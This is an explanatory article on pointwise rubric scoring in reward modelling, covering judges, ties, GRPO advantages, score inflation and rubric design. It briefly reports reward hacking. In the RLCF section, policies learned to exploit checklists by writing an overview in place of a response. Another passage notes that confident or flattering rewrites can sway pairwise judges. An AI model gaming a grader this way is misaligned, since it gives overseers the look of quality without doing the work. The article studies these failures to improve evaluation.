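# Pointwise rubric scoring of open-ended model outputs, and the ties it produces

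## Reward models, judges and rubrics

A reward model scores a language model's responses. It takes a request and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use these scores to shape how it answers people, in a stage called post-training. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an explanation is or how good a poem is, so developers use a reward model instead.

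A pointwise reward model scores each response on its own. For requests with no single correct answer, developers often build the score from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one as passed or failed. Because the score is the sum of these marks, two quite different responses often get the same total, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What the scores are for

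The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to one request, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method requires extra computation for every request and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

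Scores can also be used to produce training data. A preference pair is two responses to the same request plus a label that marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, but according to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now get their labels from a strong language model. A pointwise reward model can also supply the labels. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise scorer that works from rubrics and used it to score a batch of candidate responses to each instruction. The highest-scoring candidate became the "chosen" half of the pair and the lowest-scoring one the "rejected" half.

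Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly in training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop runs over many thousands of requests. Every score can change the policy, including the scores of mediocre responses, whereas best-of-N only requires the scorer to get the top of the ranking right.

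### Tasks a program can check, and tasks it cannot

Some tasks need no reward model. A short program can compare the response to a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer, or run the tests that come with a coding problem. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to reinforcement learning on such rewards. They are hard for a policy to exploit because they don't depend on a fallible model, but the supply of suitable tasks is limited.

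An open-ended output is a response with no single correct answer that a program could check, such as medical advice, an explanation of a scientific idea or a short story. Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Choosing the better poem is a matter of preference, whereas "Who is the president of the United States?" has a right answer.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers that brought rubrics into reinforcement learning, describes a checkable task as a special case of rubric scoring, with a single criterion, "the answer is correct", and a program in place of the judge. Equal scores can hide more differences when outputs are open-ended. Two correct answers to an arithmetic problem both score 1, and that tie is accurate because only correctness matters, but two goldfish poems with the same score may differ in every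 way a reader would care about.

### Judges, rubrics and ties

For open-ended outputs the usual evaluator is a judge: a language model that receives instructions on how to evaluate, together with the request and whatever it is to evaluate. Suppose a museum curator asks a chatbot for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. (The request comes from an example in Lambert.)

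In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, for example the list of artifacts that would serve a curator better. A well-known prompt for this, which Lambert reproduces, asks the judge to finish with "A" or "B" for the better response, or "C" for a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees only one response, such as a single list of artifacts, and rates it from 1 to 10. Absolute ratings are unreliable, partly because the judge has nothing to compare the response with. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on developing research agents, reports that about half of its pointwise scores were close to the maximum.

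A rubric breaks that single rating into smaller questions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. No single paper introduced rubrics for language models. In Wolfe's account, they developed gradually from judge prompts, as people wrote more detailed instructions and eventually separate ones for each request. The curator's request comes with a ten-item rubric.

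Each item is a criterion that the judge considers separately. In Lambert's example, "The response includes exactly five distinct artifacts" is tagged as a hard rule, which a response must meet. Another item, which calls for informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity, is tagged as a "principle", a criterion of quality that a response can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The judge's decision on a criterion is its verdict, for example "five artifacts: pass". Chen and colleagues describe the most fine-grained criteria as ones where the evaluator answers "whether" rather than "how much". A pass/fail verdict works well for counting artifacts but poorly for assessing engaging language, because language can be more or less engaging.

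A criterion's weight sets how much it counts toward the score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test set in which every rubric has two hard criteria of weight 3 and four soft ones of weight 1, for a total of 10. A response's score is the combined weight of the criteria it passes, divided by 10.

Cut down to that shape, the curator's rubric has two hard rules and four principles. The hard rules are that the response must include five artifacts and that they must come from different cultures. The principles are clear organization, no irrelevant detail, engaging language and no redundancy among the examples. One response meets both hard rules and is tidy and concise, but it reads like an inventory and two of its artifacts illustrate the same point. It scores (3 + 3 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.8. Another response that meets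 both hard rules is vivid and has varied examples, but it rambles and its dates are hard to find, so it also scores 0.8.

Two responses to the same request tie when they get exactly the same score. Xie and colleagues likewise define a tie as equality of the two normalized scores. This differs from a pairwise judge's "C", which means that the judge compared both responses and found neither better. In the museum example, the responses were never compared, and their points happened to add up to the same total. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports ties on the hard rules in 41–42% of response pairs.

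Pointwise verdicts carry more information than a pairwise choice. Xie and colleagues point out that adding up the verdicts for two responses shows which one scored higher, but knowing only which response won isn't enough to determine which criteria it passed.

### From two scores to a preference

Scores and preferences are different kinds of thing, and much of the theory of reward models depends on a formula that connects them. The Bradley-Terry model, an old model of paired comparisons, assigns response 1 a score $r_1$ and response 2 a score $r_2$. The probability that a person prefers response 1 is then

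$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The scores can therefore rank two answers to the same prompt, but they have no fixed meaning across prompts. Rubric scores run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 1, and someone who read them as Bradley-Terry scores without rescaling could never predict a preference with more than about 73% confidence.

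The most common kind of reward model learns its scores from this formula. Developers collect preference pairs and adjust the model to minimize

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

averaged over the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The training data are pairwise, yet the finished model is pointwise: it reads one response and returns one number. It has no rubric, though, and its number comes without any account of what the response did well or badly.

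DPO starts from the same formula and removes the separate reward model. Standard reinforcement learning from preferences seeks a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without drifting too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. A parameter $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. For any reward function, that problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

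$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, and $Z(x)$ a normalizing quantity that is impractical to compute. $Z(x)$ depends only on the request, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same request, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an expression that contains only the probabilities the two models assign to the two responses, and ordinary gradient descent can minimize it. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger steps on pairs that the policy orders wrongly.

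The loss does not use the scores that produced the pair, so it treats a pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 the same as one scored 0.51 and 0.50. If every candidate has the same score, none is highest or lowest, and any pair a developer forms from them has an arbitrary label.

### Learning from a group of scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that most work on rubric rewards uses. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets its baseline more cheaply. For each request the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

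$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (word or fragment of a word) in the response receives that same advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the response more likely; if negative, less likely. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 responses per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 when they trained on rubric scores.

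In a group of four responses with scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm reinforces the best response, suppresses the worst, and does nothing with the two in the middle.

If all four responses score 0.8, each score minus the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula would then give 0/0, so implementations guard against this; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on alternative training objectives, includes a small positive constant to do so. All four advantages come out as zero, which Lambert says means no update is needed. GRPO's objective also penalizes drifting from the reference model, and that penalty still applies, but it does not depend on which response was better. The policy therefore learns nothing from the group's scores, even though the developer has paid for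 four responses and for a judge to assess every criterion on each. The result is the same whether the shared score is 1.0 or 0.1.

Near-ties behave very differently from exact ties because the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give advantages of about −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the last, the same as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A method that separates tied responses by a hundredth of a point can therefore produce a full-strength update, even if that hundredth reflects no real difference in quality. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the small gap would have a correspondingly small effect.

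### Two meanings of "scoring rule"

One remedy for ties replaces the judge's pass/fail verdicts with the probabilities behind them. Jiang and colleagues call their version a "probability-based scoring rule", which is easy to confuse with the statistical term "proper scoring rule". In statistics, a scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a probability $p$, the Brier score is a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if it rains and $p^2$ if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is $q$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$. A scoring rule is "proper" if, as here, honest forecasts get the best expected score. The Bradley-Terry training loss is also a proper scoring rule, with a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the preference people actually expressed.

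Jiang and colleagues instead use the judge's probabilities to calculate a response's score. If the judge gives a 70% chance that the curator's list meets the criterion on engaging language, that figure feeds into the list's score. There is no later outcome to compare it with, and the calculation doesn't reward the judge for accuracy. Someone with human labels for each criterion could separately test the judge's probabilities with the Brier score. Without that test, a judge that is confident and wrong can give a response a high score.

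## Why scoring one response on its own is hard, and why it is done

A pointwise judge must score a response without another to compare it with. Judge models tend to score too generously, and their scores are often too close together to tell responses apart.

### Scores drift toward the top

*QUEST* tried three designs for scoring its agents' reports, and the first produced pointwise scores that clustered near the maximum.

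In that design, the judge read one report and marked each criterion as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). About half of the totals were near 1, so the scores barely separated good reports from poor ones.

The second design added a comparison with a report that a teacher model wrote for each query. The judge scored the trained model's report 1 if it won, 0.5 if it tied and 0 if it lost. Early in training, the model's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so the judge scored nearly all of them 0.

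The third design, which the team adopted, keeps a reference report but asks the judge for more than a winner. The judge sees both reports at once and gives each its own mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Weighted averages of these marks produce an overall quality $J$ between 0 and 1 for each report, and the candidate's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{candidate}}}{J_{\text{candidate}} + J_{\text{reference}}}.$$

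A candidate that scores above 0.5 beats the reference. If the reference has a $J$ of 0.80, a candidate with 0.72 scores about 0.47 and one with 0.62 scores about 0.44, whereas the win/tie/lose rule would have given both 0. For reinforcement learning, the team then rounded the scores to five reward levels: 1 for scores of 0.5 and above, 0 for scores below 0.425, and 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three narrow bands between. They accepted some ties again to make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations.

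*QUEST* suggests that the first design may have failed because a judge without a reference tends to give high scores to favor the user. Its experiments don't isolate that cause, because the third design both added a reference and changed the marking scale.

Other researchers have found the same crowding. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. On a 1–10 scale, some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models discover hypotheses, 95–98% of rubric scores in scientific domains were at least 4 out of 5. The models' average scores all fell within one point of each other, while head-to-head comparisons spread them widely. The two methods also ranked the models somewhat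 differently, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the domain.

A high score may be deserved. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, found that GPT-5-mini gave its own answers 5 out of 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 ratings, but many of those answers were to mathematics and coding problems that it may have solved. Inflation also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, Qwen judges put most solutions near 10 on a 1–10 scale, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the range. Both families scored solutions without a comparison, so the lack of one can't fully explain the inflation.

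### Preference pairs leave the level open

An obvious remedy is to train the scorer on human judgments. Most of the available judgments are preference pairs, however, and Jiang and colleagues point out that these specify neither absolute scores nor marks on individual criteria. The Bradley-Terry formula, as noted earlier, ignores any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the request. Written out for a scorer $r(x,y)$ and a shifted one, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, the cancellation is

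$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The two scorers therefore have the same training loss on any set of pairs, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

For example, suppose one scorer gives the curator's two lists of artifacts scores of 1 and 0, and gives two goldfish poems the same scores. Another scorer gives the lists 9 and 8 and the poems 3 and 2. Both scorers predict a 73% preference for the first list over the second, and for the first poem over the second. The second scorer rates the lists far above the poems, but the preference pairs can't show whether that is right, because no pair compares a list with a poem.

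The gap has no effect when scores are compared only within one request. Best-of-N picks the same winner whatever $c(x)$ is, and GRPO removes $c(x)$ when it subtracts the group mean. The gap matters when a developer applies one cutoff to many requests. *QUEST*, for instance, kept an open-ended training example only if it scored at least 0.475, which makes sense only if 0.475 means much the same thing for every request.

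Prompted judges, which have had no such training, also score at different levels. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade student essays. On a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, though all the judges correlated about equally well with human scores. Replacing a model with its successor shifted scores by up to 133 points. Calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove.

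Differences between prompts can also make a judge look more useful than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The correlation fell to 0.27 once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Selecting the response the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would achieve.

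### Few values, and unstable ones

In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available values, and two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three other judges that scored 15,406 responses. On a 0–100 scale, each judge used 33 to 37 different values and put most of its scores (75% to more than 99%) on multiples of five.

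Counting the values a judge uses overstates the resolution, because the judge may use some of them only once or twice. Gondara and colleagues therefore measured resolution as one divided by the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. If a judge used ten values equally often, two responses would match one time in ten, and the measure would be 10. By this measure, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels and a 1–5 scale had 3.3 to 4.2, so twenty times as many values gave two to three times the resolution.

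Judges also favor round numbers when those make little sense on the given scale. When Kim and colleagues asked for scores between 6.2 and 7.2, GPT-5-mini answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 on a 0–100 scale. Telling it to give the stated maximum to an excellent answer nearly eliminated the problem on a mathematics benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding open-ended prompts, 72% of scores with that instruction still differed from those given on a 0–5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100.

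The pointwise judge in *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, because steps of 0.1 often produced scores that did not fit the evidence the judge had cited.

The same response can also get different scores on different runs. Girrbach and colleagues drew ten ratings per response with some randomness in the judge's output. The steadiest judges gave their most frequent score for a response 70–80% of the time, and the least steady 40–50%. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. Sunkavalli's essay graders were steadier, and averaging at most two gradings gave a reproducibility of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Averaging made the scores more stable but did not correct a judge that was too harsh or too lenient, so the scores were still less accurate than a second trained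 human's.

Pairwise judging is also unstable, so instability is not a reason to prefer it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. Removing the randomness from the judge's output reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. The study is small and its judges are older models. Its pairs were also deliberately close, so disagreement is probably less common when one response is clearly better.

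### The same models, judging both ways

Jiang and colleagues tested prompted judges in both formats as baselines for their trained scorer. In the commercial version, GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite applied them. In the open version, a small model, Qwen-3-8B, did both. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge identified the better response.

| Judge and test | Pairwise | Pointwise |
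|---|---|---|
| Commercial models, average of ten tests | 71.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-3-8B, average of ten tests | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Commercial models, IFBench | 66.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-3-8B, IFBench | 55.6 | 50.2 |

IFBench tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows the instructions better, so random guessing would score 50%. Read literally, the commercial result of 33.6% would mean that the pointwise judge systematically favors the worse response, even though the same model picks the better one two times in three when it sees both.

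Ties are the more likely explanation for the pointwise judge's 33.6% accuracy. Jiang and colleagues do not state how they counted ties in this comparison, but giving them no credit could produce a figure this low. If the judge was right on 66.2% of the pairs it scored differently, the same rate as in the pairwise test, it must have tied on about half of all pairs to reach 33.6% overall. With half credit for each tie, its score would be about 58%. Tie rates of that size are common. In Girrbach and colleagues' study, one judge scored the preferred response strictly higher in 16.9% of pairs and at least as high in 85.9%, so it tied on 69%.

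The 29-point gap between the commercial averages is therefore a poor measure of how often pointwise judging gets the order wrong. The much smaller gap for Qwen-3-8B fits this reading if its verdicts are noisier. Noise would separate some pairs that would otherwise tie, and about half of those would be put in the right order, whereas a tie earns no credit. Jiang and colleagues give no tie rates for these baselines, so this explanation for Qwen-3-8B is a guess.

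Ties can hide differences that a judge can detect. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in both formats. It gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when comparing them directly. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed, and direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on these pairs. The test slightly favors pairwise judging because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the advantage did not hold in every follow-up test that chose among four responses on a limited budget.

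Pointwise judging can work well. Hu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-Max, a large commercial model, to score each response separately, and it reached 90.0% on RewardBench, a standard test with two responses per request. Jiang and colleagues trained their own pointwise scorer on preference pairs, and it averaged 73.1% on the ten tests, slightly above the commercial pairwise judge.

### Cost

Scoring $N$ responses separately takes $N$ evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$. For 100 responses, that is 100 scores or 4,950 comparisons. This difference is the motivation for *IRPM*, a 2026 method for training pointwise judges. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any effect of position, doubles the number of comparisons to 9,900. Adding another response requires one new score, or 100 new comparisons if each pair is judged once.

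Rubrics reduce this advantage if the judge considers each criterion in a separate call. Scoring $N$ responses on $K$ criteria then takes $NK$ calls, which is fewer than one call per pair only when $N$ exceeds $2K+1$. With ten criteria and a GRPO group of 16 responses, scoring takes 160 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120. Marking all ten criteria in one call per response reduces scoring to 16 calls.

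Some pairwise methods don't compare every pair. A knockout tournament finds a winner in $N-1$ comparisons, although it gives little information about how the losers rank. *QUEST*'s third design compares each report only with the reference, so the number of comparisons also grows in proportion to the number of reports.

### Order, cycles and distractions

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. To measure this, Gondara and colleagues ran 500 comparisons per judge in both orders, with verdicts from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of a real preference but not of a positional one, so averaging the two verdicts isolates the effect of position. Two judges favored the second position by 0.33, and a third, Nemotron, favored the first by 0.89. When Nemotron compared a response with itself,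 it declared a tie only 42.3% of the time. In a tournament that never swapped the order, it chose the first-listed of four responses for 67.5% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from an unbiased judge. A pointwise judge sees one response at a time, so it cannot have this bias.

Pairwise preferences can also contradict one another. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples with a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a large one. These contradictions may leave no consistent ranking from which to pick a best response. Scores rule this out, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C.

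Ranking several responses in a single call avoids cycles, but replacing one response can change how a judge orders the others. When Tripathi and colleagues replaced one response in a set of three, the judges reversed their order for the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. With pointwise scoring, replacing one response does not change the other scores.

In the same paper's main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Across four open models, the rewrite flipped about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. A policy trained on pairwise verdicts could therefore gain a good deal just by sounding more confident.

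In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took responses that broke one or more formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and paired them with responses that obeyed every instruction. Pairwise judging became much less accurate, especially when the violations were minor, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. This partly answers the objection that coarse scores are less affected by distraction only because they rarely change, as they would if a judge gave every response a 7. The judges were open models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

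The same paper shows that some ties are correct. When two responses followed the instructions equally well and differed only in style, separate scores tied in 85–93% of cases. Pairwise judges were allowed to declare a tie but did so in only 2–7%. Ties in Landesberg's pairs hid real differences, but breaking a tie here would mean favoring a response for its style, which the judge was told to ignore.

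### Direct use as a reward

GRPO requires a score for every response in a group, and a pointwise judge gives one directly. With a pairwise judge, Hu and colleagues explain, the developer has to compare every pair in the group, then convert the wins and losses into individual scores with a rating system such as Elo, which is used to rank chess players. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and the process must be repeated for every new group. Hu and colleagues argue that the dominance of pairwise judging is one reason judges with impressive benchmark results have often been less effective in reinforcement learning.

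## Breaking a request into criteria

A judge that marks criteria one by one can credit only what the rubric lists. If the curator's rubric has no criterion about accurate dates, a list of artifacts with invented dates loses no points for them. Whoever writes the criteria therefore chooses which differences between responses can affect the score.

### Experts and reference answers

The most expensive rubrics come from specialists. For HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, each for one conversation. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for things a response should not do. A GPT-4 judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The points for every criterion the response meets,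 including negative points, count toward the conversation's score, so that score can fall below zero. The benchmark averages these scores over all conversations, then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the criteria from a reference answer. They built about 20,000 rubrics each for medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer gives the full correction as 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150. One criterion, labeled "Essential", therefore calls for a clear recommendation of about 150. The judge can check that without knowing any medicine, but any error in the reference answer would end up in the rubric.

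Gunjal and colleagues turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. Their explicit variant has the judge mark each criterion separately and takes the weighted share passed, as in the museum example:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ depends on the criterion's label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, which covers common mistakes. The bicarbonate rubric has two Essential criteria, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A response that meets everything except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The instructions to the rubric writer describe a response that misses an Essential point as invalid, but the weighted sum takes off less than a fifth.

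In the implicit variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the rating doesn't show which criteria the response met.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on each kind of reward. The implicit variant did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The explicit variant also beat the untrained model, but they found that fixed weights can be brittle. Using the same four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) for every request worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

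Gunjal and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, using the implicit variant wherever there was a rubric.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
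| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, and turning it into criteria adds another 4 points. The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from.

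The weights seem to have mattered less than the range of criteria. In a separate comparison, a full rubric gave 37.2%, the same rubric without importance labels gave 38.8%, and one with only the Essential criteria gave 34.9%.

### Learning from good and bad responses

A reference answer shows what a good response contains, but not how responses tend to go wrong. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a request with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked for criteria that explain the preference. The model wrote both hard rules and principles. It then judged the same pair using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discarded the rubric if the model picked the rejected response. This filter tests the rubric as a whole, so a rubric that passes can still contain a bad criterion.

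Liu and colleagues used the remaining rubrics to train a rubric writer, which sees only the request, and a judge. One test request asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Its rubric lists the length limit as a hard rule and original expressions as a principle. Two judges without rubrics preferred a longer response that broke the limit, while the trained judge rejected it for that reason. The trained 8-billion-parameter system averaged 70.1% accuracy across several benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for the same base model when only prompted. Because both the rubric writer and the judge were trained, the gain can't be credited to the rubrics alone. The judge also compares responses in pairs, and Liu and colleagues leave absolute scoring as an open problem.

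*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which needs no preference labels. RLCF collects responses of varying quality from four small models. A larger model then lists the ways a response could fail, turns each into a yes/no question, and gives each question an importance from 0 to 100. The judge scores each item from 0 to 100 rather than answering yes or no, and RLCF averages 25 such scores.

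The team compared these failure-based checklists with ones written from the request alone. When they reviewed checklists for 50 instructions themselves, they preferred the failure-based ones 56% to 38%, mainly because more of the items tested just one thing. GPT-4o also picked the failure-based checklists more often, 51% to 41% across 500 instructions, but it rated their coverage slightly lower, while the team rated it higher. The failure-based checklists also worked better in training.

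Early versions of RLCF had a loophole that models sometimes learned to exploit by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, the team added an item to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100, that requires the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

Writing criteria from the request alone takes the least work, but it can make judging less accurate. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in areas such as reasoning and coding. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one written from the request alone. When the rubric writer also saw eight sample responses, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Ties may partly explain the 42.9% result, because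 a response counted as preferred only if its total score was strictly higher.

### Criteria that every response meets

Suppose $v_k(A)$ is 1 if response $A$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. The difference between two responses' scores is then

$$S(A) - S(B) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,[v_k(A) - v_k(B)]}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

If both responses meet a criterion, or neither does, its term in the numerator is zero. When a fraction $p$ of responses meet a criterion, the chance that it separates two randomly chosen responses is $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% if half meet it, 18% if nine in ten do, and zero if all or none do.

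Some researchers therefore tell the rubric writer to leave such criteria out. The instructions in *CDRRM* (2026) require every hard rule to distinguish the two answers being compared, and those in *SibylSense* (2026) advise against criteria that both responses satisfy. *QUBRIC* (2026) does the opposite. It treats content that appears in both the better and the worse response as probably essential and makes it a critical criterion. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, which writes criteria from the request alone, also keeps requirements that do not distinguish any pair of responses.

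Dropping these criteria can't change which existing response wins, but in training the rubric will also score responses that don't exist yet. Suppose every sampled list for the curator has exactly five artifacts, so the developer drops the rule requiring five. The policy could later start writing lists of three, which might score better for concision. If the developer had kept the rule, the first such list would lose 3 points out of 10. A criterion that no response meets can also become useful once the policy improves enough to meet it occasionally.

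Keeping these criteria requires extra judging and also shrinks the differences between scores, because their weights stay in the denominator. Two responses that differ on one principle are 0.1 apart under the curator's full rubric, but would be 0.25 apart without the two hard rules. GRPO cancels this shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO does not.

### Splitting broad criteria

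Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with eight sample responses to a request, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model reads them and proposes a first rubric, with about seven criteria on average. If more than two responses meet a criterion, Shen and colleagues consider it too broad and have the model propose two narrower ones.

Each proposed criterion must then pass two filters. The first rejects criteria that favor responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o, on the assumption that such criteria reward worse responses. Shen and colleagues recommend turning this filter off where people may prefer the weaker model's behavior, such as greater caution or brevity. The second removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones. The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time the average rubric has about 20 criteria.

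The reason for removing repetition comes from a simple model in which each criterion casts a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. Suppose there are $m$ equally weighted criteria, each with an average lean $\mu$ toward the right answer and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in any two has correlation $\rho$. Shen and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right).$$

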